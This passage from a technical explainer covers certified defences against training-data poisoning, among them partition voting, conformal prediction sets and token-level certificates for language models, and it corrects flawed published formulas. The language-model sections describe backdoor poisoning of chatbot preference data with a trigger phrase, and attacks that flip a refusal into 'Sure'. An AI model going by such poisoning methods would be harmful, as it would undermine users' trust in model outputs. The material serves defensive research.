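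2. A GNN trains on the enlarged set of labels. Its 50 most confident predictions in each subject become further provisional labels.
3. A new GNN trains on all of these labels and casts the partition's vote.

The update in the first step is S ← αÃS + (1 − α)Y. S contains each paper's score for each subject, Y contains the known labels, and Ã contains the edges, weighted so that papers with many links do not dominate. The setting α, 0.9 in the experiments, controls how much of each updated score comes from the paper's neighbours.

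One flipped label can produce hundreds of wrong provisional labels, but they all stay in the same partition, so the attacker still gains only one vote and DPA's certificate applies unchanged. Accuracy is usually best when spreading labels along edges is the first step, because it requires no training and ten labels are too few to train a good network.

To defend against changed edges, the method first trains a GNN on the sparse graph in each partition. It then links pairs of papers that this GNN assigns to the same subject with high confidence, usually adding up to 20 times as many edges as the original graph had. A second GNN trains on the expanded graph.

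With self-training, accuracy without an attack rose to about 80% when the partitions divided the labels, 76% when they divided the edges and 67% when they divided both. With 80 label partitions on Cora-ML, the certified radius is at most 40 flips. The edge certificate used 800 partitions, so it can cover at most 400 changes, or about 5% of the edges.

On a version of Cora-ML with only two subjects, Gosch and colleagues compared ST-GPA with LabelCert, the exact method for small training sets. When the attacker could flip 5% of the labels, ST-GPA certified 66.5% of the test papers as correct and LabelCert 68.7%. At 10%, ST-GPA certified 36.2% and LabelCert 32.6%. ST-GPA's result at 5% had a standard deviation of 17.8 points between runs, so it is weak evidence about which method is better at that level. ST-GPA's practical advantage is that it also works on much larger graphs.

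For edges, the possible benefit depends on how much the links improve accuracy. On Cora-ML, a GCN trained on all the data was more accurate than the MLP by less than five points. On PubMed, a citation graph with 19,717 papers, the difference was over ten points. On CiteSeer, the GCN was less accurate than the MLP, so a defender may do better to ignore the edges there.

Certifying against both attacks at once requires a large graph. On the smaller graphs, dividing both labels and edges limited the defender to about ten partitions, and hardly any predictions could be certified against even one change. On PubMed, which is larger, the method worked with 250 partitions.

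Self-training also relies on linked papers usually having the same subject. In artificial graphs, it began to help when at least 60% of the edges connected nodes of the same class, and it worked well when the share exceeded 70%. In Cora, a related citation graph, the share is 81%. A network whose links mostly connect different classes, such as buyers and sellers, would need another method.

The label certificate can handle large graphs. On a graph of 169,343 papers, training took 41 seconds per partition. The edge certificate can't yet handle graphs that large, because finding and learning from so many additional edges takes too long.

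Actual attacks have done little damage in tests so far. Gosch and colleagues added edges designed to mislead a single GCN rather than a vote, and the accuracy of a vote with 800 partitions stayed about the same. Li and colleagues found that 40 changes by a known attack lowered accuracy on Cora-ML from 67.5% to 66.1%. But nobody has yet developed a strong attack that takes the partitions into account.

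### Returning several possible labels

A classifier that can't tell whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog could return both labels. Conformal prediction is a method for choosing sets of labels that contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The defender sets aside some labelled examples, called calibration data, and records the score that the trained classifier gives to the right label for each. They choose a threshold that about 90% of these scores reach. For a new image, the system returns every label whose score reaches the threshold. If the image comes from the same source as the calibration data, the set contains the right label with a probability of at least 90%.

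An attacker can poison the training data, the calibration data or both. The attacker may try to remove a class, perhaps the correct one, from a prediction set, or to add so many classes that the set becomes useless. Scholten and Günnemann (2024), in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, certify each set separately against removals and additions. Inserting, deleting or relabelling an example counts as one change, and altering an image counts as two.

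To protect against poisoned training data, the defender trains a DPA ensemble and bases each class's score on its share of the votes. Since r changes to the training data can affect at most r votes, the defender can calculate the highest and lowest possible score of each class.

Poisoning can also change the threshold, because the poisoned models score the calibration images. The defender therefore calculates the lowest and highest possible thresholds from the range of possible scores for those images. A class is sure to stay in the set if its lowest possible score reaches the highest possible threshold, and sure to stay out if its highest possible score is below the lowest possible threshold.

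To protect against poisoned calibration data, the defender also divides that data by a hash. Each part gives its own threshold, which determines a set of classes for the new image. One changed calibration example affects only one of these sets. The final prediction set contains the classes that appear in enough of them.

Scholten and Günnemann call this a majority vote, but their threshold is higher than a simple majority. With 22 parts and a target of 90%, their formula requires at least 18 votes. This makes it much easier to remove a class than to add one. A class that appears in all 22 sets drops out if the attacker removes it from five, so a certificate against removal can cover at most four changes. A class that appears in none has to enter 18 sets, so a certificate against additions can cover up to 17 changes.

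The results on CIFAR-10 reflect this difference. With four poisoned calibration examples, over 93% of the sets were provably safe from losing a class, and with 15, over 87% were provably safe from gaining one. The table compares the guarantees against losing a class for the three kinds of attack.

| Attacker can poison | Training partitions | Calibration parts | Average set size | Sets containing the right class | Sets certified against removal |
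|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| calibration data | none | 22 | 0.94 | 90.2% | over 93%, with 4 changes |
| training data | 100 | none | 3.18 | 90.7% | over 34%, with 4 changes |
| both | 100 | 40 | 3.41 | 92% | over 31%, with 3 changes to each |

An average size of 0.94 means that at least 6% of the sets were empty. An empty set has no class to lose, so these sets improve the first result even though they are useless.

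Protecting the calibration data has little downside, because the classifier can still train on all its data. The sets become over three times as large when the training data is protected too, and the guarantee is still weak. With four poisoned examples among 50,000, the proof does not rule out the loss of a class from about two thirds of the sets.

On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the prediction sets contained 43 classes on average with 100 training partitions. Using models pretrained on ImageNet reduced the average to 18, but the guarantee then covers only the fine-tuning data. The average stayed below four when only the calibration data was divided, into up to 26 parts, so a defender who trusts the training data is better off not partitioning it.

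The size of the calibration set limits the number of calibration parts. For a target of 90%, each part must still have at least nine examples after the attacker's deletions, or it can't produce a usable threshold.

### A gap in the coverage proof

Scholten and Günnemann also claim that, without poisoning, the combined set has the full 90% probability of containing the right class. Their proof treats the 22 sets as if each had an independent 90% chance of containing it. But some images are harder than others, so if one set misses the right class, the rest are more likely to miss it too.

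Suppose every set contains the right class for 80% of the images, and each set has a 50% chance of containing it for the other 20%. Each set then contains the right class 90% of the time. But an image in the difficult 20% has only about a 0.2% chance of getting 18 votes for the right class, so the combined set contains the right class only about 80% of the time.

The voting rule comes from *Merging uncertainty sets via majority vote* (Gasparin and Ramdas, 2024). Gasparin and Ramdas warn that the rule requires a fixed target, such as an unknown average, and the label of a randomly chosen image is not fixed. They also prove a weaker bound that holds for any sets, however closely related. With 22 sets and a minimum of 18 votes, this bound guarantees only 56% coverage. For a simple majority it guarantees 80%, a result that also appears in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024).

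The measured coverage was 90.2%, so the gap may not matter much in practice. The gap also doesn't affect the certificates against poisoning, which compare the prediction set before and after an attack, whether or not the set contains the right class.

### Why certifying each token is not enough

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In an ensemble, every model votes on the next token, the token with the most votes is added to the text, and all the models continue from there. Each vote is a classification with tens of thousands of classes, so DPA's formula gives a radius for each token.

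That radius holds only if the text before the token stays the same. Suppose three successive tokens have radii of 9, 2 and 8. An attacker with three poisoned examples may be able to change the second token. The models would then predict the third token from different text, so its radius of 8 would no longer apply.

Ghitu and Wicker therefore use the smallest radius of any token in the passage, which is 2 in this example. With up to two changes to the training data, the first token stays the same, so all the models choose the second token given the same preceding text as before. The second token then stays the same too, and so on to the end of the passage.

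Most changes to a text are harmless, such as when poisoning makes a cleaning tip begin with "To" instead of "You". But a tip to mix bleach with ammonia could hurt someone. Ghitu and Wicker distinguish stability, which means that the output doesn't change, from validity, which means that a chosen harmful output can't appear. An attacker usually has to change many more votes to make a particular token win than to make the current winner lose.

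### Working out the cost of one harmful token

Suppose 20 models vote 9, 7, 3 and 1 for four possible next tokens, and the token with one vote is harmful. By changing one vote, an attacker can make the first two tokens tie at 8, and the second then wins if the tie rule favors it. By changing two votes, the attacker can put the second token ahead by 9 to 7.

Making the harmful token win requires changing more votes. If the attacker changes r votes, the harmful token ends up with at most 1 + r. It wins outright only if every other token has at most r votes, so the attacker must take away any other token's votes above r.

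| Changed votes (r) | Votes for the harmful token | Most that another token may keep | Votes to take away | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 + 3 = 8 | no |
| 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 + 2 = 6 | no |
| 6 | 7 | 6 | 3 + 1 = 4 | yes |

In general, if the harmful token starts with v votes and the others have V₁, V₂ and so on, the attacker needs the smallest r for which

Σ max(0, Vᵢ − (v + r − 1)) ≤ r

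Here that is 6, so the vote is provably safe from this token with up to five changes. If the harmful token wins ties, the attacker needs only five changes, so the vote is safe with up to four.

For a harmful phrase, Ghitu and Wicker give the models the beginning of the phrase and calculate how many poisoned training examples it would take to make them add the next token. They repeat this for each token and use the lowest number. That is safe but pessimistic if the aim is to rule out the whole phrase. The same poisoned dataset has to make the models add every token, so the highest number would also be a valid bound. Neither bound covers the same advice in different words, or the same phrase later in the answer.

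### Errors in the printed formulas

Ghitu and Wicker's Targeted Partition Aggregation algorithm calculates how many votes must change for a harmful token to win. It lowers the leading tokens' votes step by step until the harmful token can overtake them. The idea is sound, but the printed formula includes the harmful token's starting votes. If that token trails by 9 votes to 10, one change is enough, but the formula gives 10. For the votes 9, 7, 3 and 1, it gives the right answer, 6, only because rounding down cancels the extra vote. A defender can fix the formula by subtracting those starting votes.

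The main text and the appendix also differ on what the result means. The guarantee in the main text covers budgets below the calculated number, while the one in the appendix also covers the number itself. Only the main text's version is safe, because the number is meant to be a budget at which an attack might succeed.

The integer program for certifying many prompts together has two more errors. It finds the largest share of prompts that the attacker can change, but the theorem uses this as the share that stays safe, which should be one minus the result. The program also lets the attacker change only models that already vote for the harmful token, and according to the appendix, the attacker has no reason to change those models.

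Only the code could show whether the experiments contain the same errors.

### Choosing a tool

Ghitu and Wicker tested their method on an assistant that chooses which of 150 software tools to call. They divided 50,000 training examples into 500 partitions of 100 and fine-tuned a model with about a billion parameters on each. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. They did not report the accuracy of one model fine-tuned on all the examples, so it is unknown how much accuracy was lost by dividing the data.

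The median radius was 249, just below the maximum of 250 and equal to about 0.5% of the training data. In this test, every other valid tool call counted as harmful, so the attacker only had to make some other tool win the vote. DPA's ordinary radius already measures this. A true median of 249 would mean that, on at least half of the requests, nearly all 500 models agreed.

Such agreement is possible because all the models start from the same pretrained model. But the printed formula would also give 250 for a vote of 300 to 200, which an attacker could overturn with about 50 changes. If the experiment used that formula, the reported median may be far too high.

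Each answer took 150 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. Running all the models in parallel would remove the delay without reducing the computation. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the ensemble up to 5.9 times faster, since the models can share the earlier layers. Accuracy fell to 54% and the median radius to 163.

### Learning from human preferences

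In a second experiment, the attacker could poison the preference data used to make a chatbot more helpful and less harmful. Each example contains two answers to the same prompt and records which one people preferred. Ghitu and Wicker divided a public dataset of this kind into 20 partitions and tuned three small language models on each. The table shows the results for one of these models, OLMo-1B.

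| Guarantee | 1 change | 5 changes | 9 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token stays the same, plain vote | 94.64% | 70.21% | 45.54% |
| First token stays the same, run-off | 100% | 96.33% | 62.01% |
| First token can't become the harmful one | 100% | 99.10% | 54.78% |
| Average number of tokens that stay the same, plain vote | 6.14 | 1.44 | 0.50 |
| Average number of tokens that stay the same, run-off | 8.09 | 3.65 | 0.80 |
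| Average number of tokens before the harmful text could appear | 20.78 | 19.34 | 9.21 |

The first token matters because some attacks work by making a model begin with "Sure" instead of "Sorry". Beyond the first token, the guarantee that the output stays the same covers only a few words. The run-off helped much more than on images, where it gained at most 3 to 4 points. This is probably because there are many more possible tokens than image classes, so more votes go to tokens that can't win.

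At nine changes, certifying prompts in batches of 100 raised the share of first tokens guaranteed to stay the same only from 45.54% to 46.28%, but it raised the share guaranteed not to become harmful from 54.78% to 99%. The second gain needs checking before anyone relies on it, because the printed program contains errors.

The models can also vote on phrases of several tokens. Checking for a harmful text five tokens at a time requires a fifth as many rounds of voting. Longer phrases would reduce the number of rounds further, but the models might split their votes among slightly different wordings. In the experiments, later phrases had larger radii than earlier ones because many answers had turned into standard refusals by then. Such answers are hard to change but may not be useful.

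### An attack beyond the certificate

With 20 partitions, a certificate can cover at most ten changes. Ghitu and Wicker also tried a much larger attack, which poisoned about 10% of the preference data to make the chatbot mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla, whenever a prompt ended with "What do you think?"

The ensemble resisted the attack better than a single model in all 24 comparisons. In the most successful attack on a single model, the trigger raised the share of answers mentioning Tesla by 48.9 percentage points over a clean model, compared with 5.7 points for the ensemble. In other cases, the single model already resisted well, and the increase fell only from 1.3 points to 0.3.

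Each model in the ensemble trained for 250 steps, while the single model trained for 5,000. This kept the total amount of training equal, but the short training may itself have prevented the models from learning the trigger, and they may also have learned less from the honest examples. Ghitu and Wicker checked that the ensemble rarely mentioned the subject without the trigger, but they did not compare how helpful its answers were.

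## Checking that the conditions of the proof hold

The formula for the certified radius uses only the vote counts, so a defender can compute a radius even if the proof does not apply to the ensemble. The defender cannot detect a mistake in splitting the data or training the models from the radius alone. DPA's proof requires that inserting or deleting an example change only the model trained on that example's partition, and several common machine learning practices break this condition.

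The defender can catch many of these mistakes by adding a single example to the raw data, rerunning every later step, and comparing the new model files with the old ones byte by byte. At most one model should differ. A different example might still change more than one model, so it helps to repeat the test with extreme examples, such as an enormous email.

### Assigning each example by its own content

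Suppose a defender assigns six emails, A to F, to three partitions in turn, following their order in the file. An attacker then inserts a new email, X, in fourth place. The table compares this with assignment by a hash that happens to produce the same three groups before the insertion.

| Partition | By position, before | By position, after | By hash, before | By hash, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
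| 1 | A, D | A, X, F | A, D | A, D |
| 2 | B, E | B, D | B, E | B, E, X |
| 3 | C, F | C, E | C, F | C, F |

When the defender assigns emails to partitions by position, inserting X pushes D, E and F back by one place. Every partition then gets a new combination of emails, so all three models can change. With 50 partitions, a unanimous vote would appear to have a radius of 24 or 25, although a single insertion could change all 50 models.

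The test example's position in the file matters. If X had been inserted at the front, A and D would still have shared a partition, and so would B and E. Apart from the numbering, only one group would have changed, so a defender who tried only that case might miss the fault.

Levine and Feizi let the hash depend only on the value of the example. Serial numbers that a database assigns on arrival can't be used, because one extra email shifts the number of every later one. The hash function also has to stay the same between runs. Python's built-in hash for text, for example, changes by default each time the program starts, so running the assignment twice gives different partitions.

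Sorting the images and then dealing them out, as SS-DPA does, is safe only against label flips, because an inserted image shifts every image after it into a different partition. But sorting makes the partitions equal in size. With 3,000 partitions of MNIST, SS-DPA's median radius was 645 label flips with sorting and 606 with hashing. With 1,000 partitions of CIFAR-10, the medians were 392 and 387. A defender who isn't sure that the images are clean therefore loses little by hashing.

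Repeated images can break even the label-flip guarantee. Suppose two identical images have labels 3 and 5, and the program orders them by label. If the attacker changes the 3 to a 7, the two images swap places and two partitions change. Levine and Feizi checked their datasets for repeats before sorting. For the traffic signs, they sorted the original photographs, because shrinking them to a common size could have made two of them identical.

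### Training that gives the same model twice

The proof treats each partition as an unordered set, but most neural networks learn from examples in sequence and end up slightly different if the sequence changes. Levine and Feizi sort the examples within each partition before training, so their original order has no effect.

Training also uses random numbers, for the starting weights and for augmentations such as random crops. A seed makes these numbers repeatable, but the defender has to reset it before training each model. If the models instead train one after another from a single random sequence, an extra example in partition 1 can use up more of the numbers and change the ones that every later model gets.

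Levine and Feizi seed each model with the number of its partition. Using the same seed for every model is equally valid but makes their mistakes more alike. With SS-DPA and 3,000 partitions of MNIST, separate seeds raised the accuracy of the vote from 91.60% to 93.90%, although the individual models were slightly less accurate and the median radius fell from 663 to 645.

Fixing the random seeds does not guarantee identical numerical results. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) notes that batching inputs can change the order of the calculations and their results, so a model's vote on a borderline input could depend on the other inputs in its batch.

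The defender can look for such problems by training the ensemble twice on the same data and comparing the votes. If two votes differ, subtracting two from the radius does not repair the certificate, because five might differ in the next run.

Text generation adds another source of chance, because a language model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks unlikely tokens. The certificate requires each model to cast the same vote every time. The defender can ensure this by having each model vote for its most probable token or by fixing the random numbers in advance. Ghitu and Wicker also require a fixed rule for breaking ties. They ran their attack tests at temperatures of 0.25 and 0.8. At those settings, the certificate would apply only if the random choices were repeatable.

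### What random bagging avoids

The bagging certificate of Jia and colleagues allows training to be random, because its label probabilities average over random starting weights, crops and small hardware differences. Training all the models from one sequence of random numbers is also harmless here, because later models still get random numbers of the same kind.

The defender still has to allow for estimation error and hide the choice of subsamples from the attacker until the data are fixed. Chen and colleagues, who certify the vote of a fixed set of models, require both the subsampling and the training to be repeatable.

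Training on random subsamples does not protect against poison that reaches every model by another route. If all the models use something computed from the whole dataset, a model can be poisoned even if its subsample contains no poisoned examples.

### Information that reaches every model

Image classifiers often rescale pixel values using the average brightness of the training images. If the defender computes that average over the whole dataset, one new image changes the numbers that every model trains on. Levine and Feizi found that the published code they started from did this even when training on a small part of the dataset. They called it a minor error and corrected it by computing the averages separately for each partition.

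The error may have little effect on accuracy, but the proof requires that the other models not change at all, and some kinds of rescaling give an attacker much more influence. Suppose a spam filter divides the number of links in each email by the largest number in the dataset. If honest emails have up to 20 links, their scaled values run from 0 to 1. After an attacker inserts one email with 2,000 links, those values all lie between 0 and 0.01 in every partition.

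The same problem arises if a filter keeps only the 10,000 most common words, or removes outliers by their distance from the average email. One inserted message can change the word list for all the models or cause honest emails to be removed from many partitions. The defender can avoid this by running these steps separately in each partition.

Preprocessing each example independently of the others does not invalidate the proof. Levine and Feizi adjusted the contrast of each traffic-sign photograph separately. With 50 partitions, this raised the accuracy of the vote from 89.20% to 91.84% and the median radius from 20 to 23.

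Settings such as the learning rate pose the same problem as the choice of k, because one poisoned example may change which value is chosen and so change all the models. The simplest solution is to fix the settings in advance or choose them on trusted data. Another option is to train a full ensemble for each possible setting. If all the ensembles give an input the same class, the smallest of their radii holds whichever setting the poisoned data would have led to.

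Shared features, as in SS-DPA or transfer learning, are the most serious leak. An attacker who poisons them can change every vote at once, even in a unanimous ensemble of 1,000 models with an apparent radius of about 500. The insertion test can't detect poison in a pretrained network, because the defender downloads the network and never retrains it. The defender can only check where the network came from and who could have changed its training data.

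### When the data are already poisoned

The certificates so far compare a clean dataset with a future poisoned one. In practice, the defender's data may already be poisoned, and the defender may never see the clean version. Ghitu and Wicker point out that partitioning does not require clean training data, because the number of changes between two datasets is the same in both directions.

Suppose a filter trained on the defender's data marks a message as spam, with a radius of 9. If an attacker has already inserted six emails, the unseen clean dataset is six deletions away, which is within the radius. A filter trained on the clean data would therefore also have marked the message as spam. The defender can conclude this without knowing which six emails are malicious.

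*BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) calls the two views equivalent. *PECAN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023) proves the version for poisoned data as a separate theorem for its defence.

The guarantee also covers later attacks. If the attacker inserts nine more emails, the new dataset is fifteen changes from the clean data. But both are within nine changes of the data in hand, so the ensembles trained on all three datasets give the message the same class.

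For random bagging, the direction does matter, because deletions do less harm than insertions. In the earlier MNIST example with label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius was 353 for insertions and 957 for deletions. If the defender measures those probabilities on data that may already be poisoned, and the attacker only inserted examples, then the clean data can be reached by deletions alone and the radius of 957 applies.

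A defender can't tell from the radius whether the data are poisoned. Suppose 11 models would vote 6 to 5 for "legitimate" if trained on clean emails. An attacker who inserts six emails, one for each model that would vote "legitimate", could make the vote unanimous for "spam", with a radius of 5. The certificate is correct, since the clean dataset is six changes away, but the defender could mistake the large radius for evidence that the prediction is secure.

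Even when the clean dataset is within the radius, the clean ensemble's answer may be wrong, and the certificate then preserves that mistake.

### Inputs that contain a trigger

DPA's theorem compares two ensembles on the same input. A radius computed for an image with a backdoor trigger therefore guarantees the answer that the clean ensemble would give to the image *with the trigger*. That answer may differ from the clean ensemble's answer to the original image, because a trigger such as a black square over a stop sign can mislead even a model trained without poisoned examples.

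Wang and Feizi say that voting protects against backdoors if the trigger works only when the training data is poisoned. Hammoudeh and Lowd do not make that assumption, and their comparison lists DPA as a defence against poisoning but not against backdoors.

An experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows how much this assumption matters. They used EMBER, a dataset of 600,000 software files for training malware detectors, with 2,351 features per file. The attack altered 600 of the files (0.1%) so that a detector would learn to treat certain feature values as signs of harmless software. It then gave malware those values by changing at most three features.

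DPA with 3,000 partitions classified 33.91% of the malware with triggers as harmless, even though each of these predictions had a radius of at least 1,200. That radius covers 600 altered files, because each alteration counts as two changes. If the other conditions held, a clean ensemble would have made the same mistakes, so the trigger worked on these files without help from the poison. The certificates were valid, but they did not cover the effect of the trigger itself.

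### Checking each model for triggers with PECAN

PECAN, the defence that Zhang and colleagues tested in this experiment, adds a second proof to DPA. For each model, it uses an existing method to check whether any trigger of a stated size could change the model's answer to the input. If the method can't rule this out, PECAN treats the model as abstaining. The certified radius is

radius = ⌊(N₁ − N₂ − N₃ − [c′ < c]) / 2⌋

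Here N₁ is the number of models that provably keep voting for the winner c, N₂ is the number that provably keep voting for the runner-up c′, and N₃ is the number that abstain. The formula assumes that the attacker can make every abstaining model vote for the runner-up using the trigger alone.

Suppose 21 models vote 17 to 4 for "spam". Plain DPA gives a radius of 6. If 15 of the spam votes and three of the others are provably safe from triggers, the other three models abstain and the radius falls to 4. But as long as the trigger is within the stated size, this radius guarantees the answer that the clean ensemble would give to the message *without* the trigger.

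With three or more classes, the printed definition can give a radius that is too large. Suppose 11 models provably vote for class A, four provably vote for class C, and five vote for class B without a proof. B is the runner-up by total votes, so the formula subtracts B's 0 provable votes and the five unproven votes from A's 11, which gives a radius of (11 − 0 − 5)/2 = 3 if A wins ties. But two poisoned examples could move two of A's votes and all five unproven votes to C, which would then win 11 to 9. A defender can fix this by replacing B's provable votes in the formula with the largest number of provable votes for any rival. Here that number is C's four, and the radius becomes (11 − 4 − 5)/2 = 1.

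The table shows results for the malware test and for a two-class version of CIFAR-10 in which the attacker put an 8 × 8 pixel patch on 0.2% of the training images. Both tasks have only two classes, so the problem with the formula does not affect them. For the certified defences, a prediction whose radius does not cover the attack counts as an abstention.

| Test and defence | Attack succeeds | Correct despite trigger | Abstains with trigger | Correct on clean inputs |
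|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware, no defence | 67.16% | 32.84% | – | 98.37% |
| Malware, DPA | 33.91% | 41.89% | 24.20% | 79.06% |
| Malware, PECAN | 2.19% | 29.46% | 68.35% | 42.44% |
| Malware, feature partitions | 0.72% | 34.28% | 65.00% | 76.41% |
| Two-class CIFAR-10, no defence | 95.54% | 4.46% | – | 89.74% |
| Two-class CIFAR-10, DPA | 6.21% | 24.60% | 69.19% | 70.00% |
| Two-class CIFAR-10, PECAN | 0.87% | 22.86% | 77.27% | 69.60% |

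PECAN stopped nearly all the attacks, but mostly by abstaining. It also abstained on 56.42% of the malware test set without triggers, which would be hard to accept in a working virus scanner. When Zhang and colleagues made it classify every file, the attack succeeded on 25.47% of them. Against a simple outlier filter, it succeeded on 28.74%, with a standard error of almost nine percentage points, so the difference is too small to favour either method.

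Hammoudeh and Lowd's method of dividing the features among the models did better on the malware, where the trigger was small and always in the same features. On the images, it abstained every time because each model received only a few pixels.

The image results also benefited from a favourable choice of settings. Zhang and colleagues set the strictness of PECAN's trigger check to maximise the difference between accuracy and the attack's success rate, but a defender who has not seen the attack can't measure this difference. In a similar test on MNIST, the chosen setting made PECAN identical to plain DPA, so the additional proof did not contribute to its low attack success rate of 0.46%.

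PECAN also needs networks for which it can prove resistance to triggers. With one of the stronger proof methods, checking 100 networks on a single image from a reduced version of ImageNet took 42 minutes.

### Blurring the trigger with BagFlip

BagFlip extends random bagging by randomly changing some features in the training subsamples and in the input, so that an input with a trigger often looks the same as one without.

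For example, suppose each pixel is black or white, the noise keeps each pixel's value with a probability of 80%, and the attacker's trigger changes one pixel. That pixel has its original value in 80% of the noisy copies of the clean image, but in only 20% of the noisy copies of the image with the trigger.

Suppose the models answer correctly on 90% of the noisy copies of the clean image. In the worst case, they are right whenever the pixel has its original value and in half of the other cases. The pixel has its original value in only 20% of the noisy copies of the image with the trigger, so the models would be right on 20% + 80%/2 = 60% of those copies, and the majority vote would still be correct. If they were right on only 85% of the clean copies, the worst case would be 40%, and the vote could be wrong. Even without poisoned training data, the label probability must be above 87.5% to guarantee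 that a one-pixel trigger can't change the vote.

BagFlip covers both parts of the attack by combining this calculation with the probability of drawing poisoned examples. Zhang and colleagues tested it on telling handwritten 0s from 1s, with an attacker who could change one pixel in each poisoned image and one in the input. BagFlip certified 96.5% of the test images as correct with 1.5% of the training data poisoned, and 84.6% with 3% poisoned. An earlier method certified no images at either level of poisoning.

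BagFlip certified 34.6% on the two-class version of CIFAR-10 with 0.1% of the data poisoned. On the full CIFAR-10 and on EMBER, its certified radii against backdoors were almost zero, because these tasks tolerate much less noise. PECAN later certified more inputs than BagFlip on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and EMBER against triggers that change one feature.

BagFlip's noise can also reduce the share of test images it certifies when there is no trigger. With 0.27% of the MNIST training images altered arbitrarily, plain bagging certified 85.45% of the test images, compared with 74.50% for BagFlip. BagFlip is therefore useful mainly when triggers are a concern and the task tolerates noise.

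### A checklist before relying on a radius

- Add, delete and reorder examples, and check that all the others stay in their partitions.
- For a partitioned ensemble, train twice on the same data and check that every model and every vote is identical.
- Add one extreme example to the raw data, including in the middle of the file, and check that at most one model changes.
- List everything that the models share, such as scaling constants, word lists, settings and pretrained networks, and find out who could have influenced it.
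- For random bagging, draw the subsamples after the data are fixed, and keep the draw secret until then.
- Decide whether the attacker can also change the input. If so, use a certificate that covers triggers and state the largest trigger it allows.

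## Judging what a certified number is worth

A radius that passes these checks is valid, but it may still be of little use. In DPA's results on CIFAR-10, a vote among 50 models has a guarantee against ten insertions or deletions for 46% of the test images. Rewriting an image takes one deletion and one insertion, so this guarantee covers only five rewritten images. The vote gets 70% of the test images right when nobody attacks, so about a third of its correct answers have no guarantee at this budget.

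Percentages can hide how large a budget is. Ten images are 0.02% of the CIFAR-10 training set, while 2% of the 13,007 training images of handwritten 1s and 7s is about 260 images. It helps to convert every budget to a number of examples before making comparisons.

### Which model to compare with

The accuracy of a vote is hard to judge without the accuracy of a single model trained on all the data. On ImageNet, for example, a vote among models trained on 16 partitions could withstand up to eight insertions, but it was right on 18% of the images, compared with 53% for a single network.

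Whether a vote is worth its loss of accuracy in normal months depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose a single spam filter gets 95% of emails right in a normal month and 50% in a month with a successful attack. A vote gets 90% right in a normal month, and its certified accuracy against the attack is 70%. The vote loses 5 points in normal months and gains at least 20 in months with an attack, so it is more accurate on average if more than one month in five has an attack. This comparison treats all errors alike, and a company that fears losing one particular email may accept a larger loss of accuracy.

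A certified accuracy can also be compared with the accuracy of a model that never learns from the untrusted data. In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a classifier of retinal scans on a rare disease it had not seen. When the certificate allowed for about 600 wrong labels among the 3,000 rare-disease scans in each batch, the certified accuracy fell to the accuracy of the original classifier. If more labels could be wrong, the defender could guarantee higher accuracy by leaving the new scans out.

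The crudest baseline for comparison is a program that always predicts the same class. Poisoning cannot change its predictions, so its certified accuracy at any poisoning budget equals the share of test examples in that class. With two equally common classes, that is 50%.

### Differential privacy and randomised smoothing

Differential privacy is a property of training methods that include randomness. It limits how much one person's data can affect the result. For two datasets X and X′ that differ in one example, and any set of outcomes B,

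P(B after training on X) ≤ e^ε · P(B after training on X′) + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ give a stronger guarantee. The standard method, DP-SGD, limits how much each example can contribute to a training step and adds random noise. Ma, Zhu and Hsu showed in 2019 that this also limits poisoning, because the effect of changing r examples is bounded by applying the differential privacy inequality r times. Their bound is on expected accuracy over the randomness in training, so it doesn't certify any particular prediction.

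Randomised smoothing trains many models on randomly altered copies of the data and lets them vote. If the random changes are strong enough, a clean dataset and a slightly poisoned one produce similar copies, so the vote can't change much. Rosenfeld and colleagues (2020) flip labels at random to certify predictions against an attacker who flips labels. They use linear models, for which they can compute the certificate efficiently.

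Jia and colleagues compared bagging with both approaches on the 1s and 7s. Bagging certified 96.95% of the images against 50 poisoned examples, while the other methods certified none. They trained 1,000 models for each method and chose the noise levels so that all methods had similar certified accuracy without poisoning.

The zero for smoothing depends on a conversion. Jia and colleagues used a version of smoothing that randomly flips both pixels and labels, and its certificate is measured in changed values. An attacker who rewrites an image can change 785 values, the 784 pixels and the label, so they divided the certified number by 785 and rounded down. Smoothing would have had to certify 39,250 changed values to cover 50 rewritten images. The conversion is valid for that attacker, but the result provides little evidence about how smoothing compares with bagging against label flips, the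 attack that Rosenfeld and colleagues had in mind.

Differential privacy already counts examples, so the budget needed no conversion. But Jia and colleagues had to compare a bound on expected accuracy with a share of individually certified images. The bound also guarantees practically nothing at 50 changes, because their ε of 0.3 then allows a probability to change by a factor of e^15, or about 3.3 million.

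Later work has improved these bounds. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* certifies individual predictions by a vote among many models trained with DP-SGD. It uses the best δ for every ε instead of a single (ε, δ) pair, and checks each mix of insertions and deletions separately. This certified more predictions than a 2023 analysis. The paper also identified an error in that analysis, which did not account for how the effect on a training step grows with the number of poisoned examples, so its published radii may be too large.

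### Following one model through its training

Abstract Gradient Training, which Sosnin and colleagues used for the retinal scans, certifies a single model. It keeps a lower and an upper bound for each of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At every training step, it computes how far poisoned examples could push each parameter. One inserted example could otherwise have an unlimited effect, so the method clips each example's contribution to between −κ and κ. Then n inserted examples can add at most nκ in either direction. A prediction is safe if every model within the final bounds gives the same answer.

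The bounds are often much too wide, because they are computed as if the attacker could do the worst to every parameter at once. In one test, the attacker could flip one of 128 labels and the model had ten parameters. The fast method gave bounds with a total width of 340 in two seconds. Calculating each parameter's range exactly reduced the total width to 15 but took 54 minutes.

In November 2025, Sosnin and colleagues compared Abstract Gradient Training with published results for DPA and Rosenfeld's smoothing against label flips on MNIST. DPA certified more at every budget, but it needed 3,000 models and about 20 hours, whereas Abstract Gradient Training took a few seconds. Abstract Gradient Training beat smoothing only when the attacker could flip few labels. The methods did not use the same base models and image features, so some of these differences may come from the classifiers.

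### Attackers who can change examples only slightly

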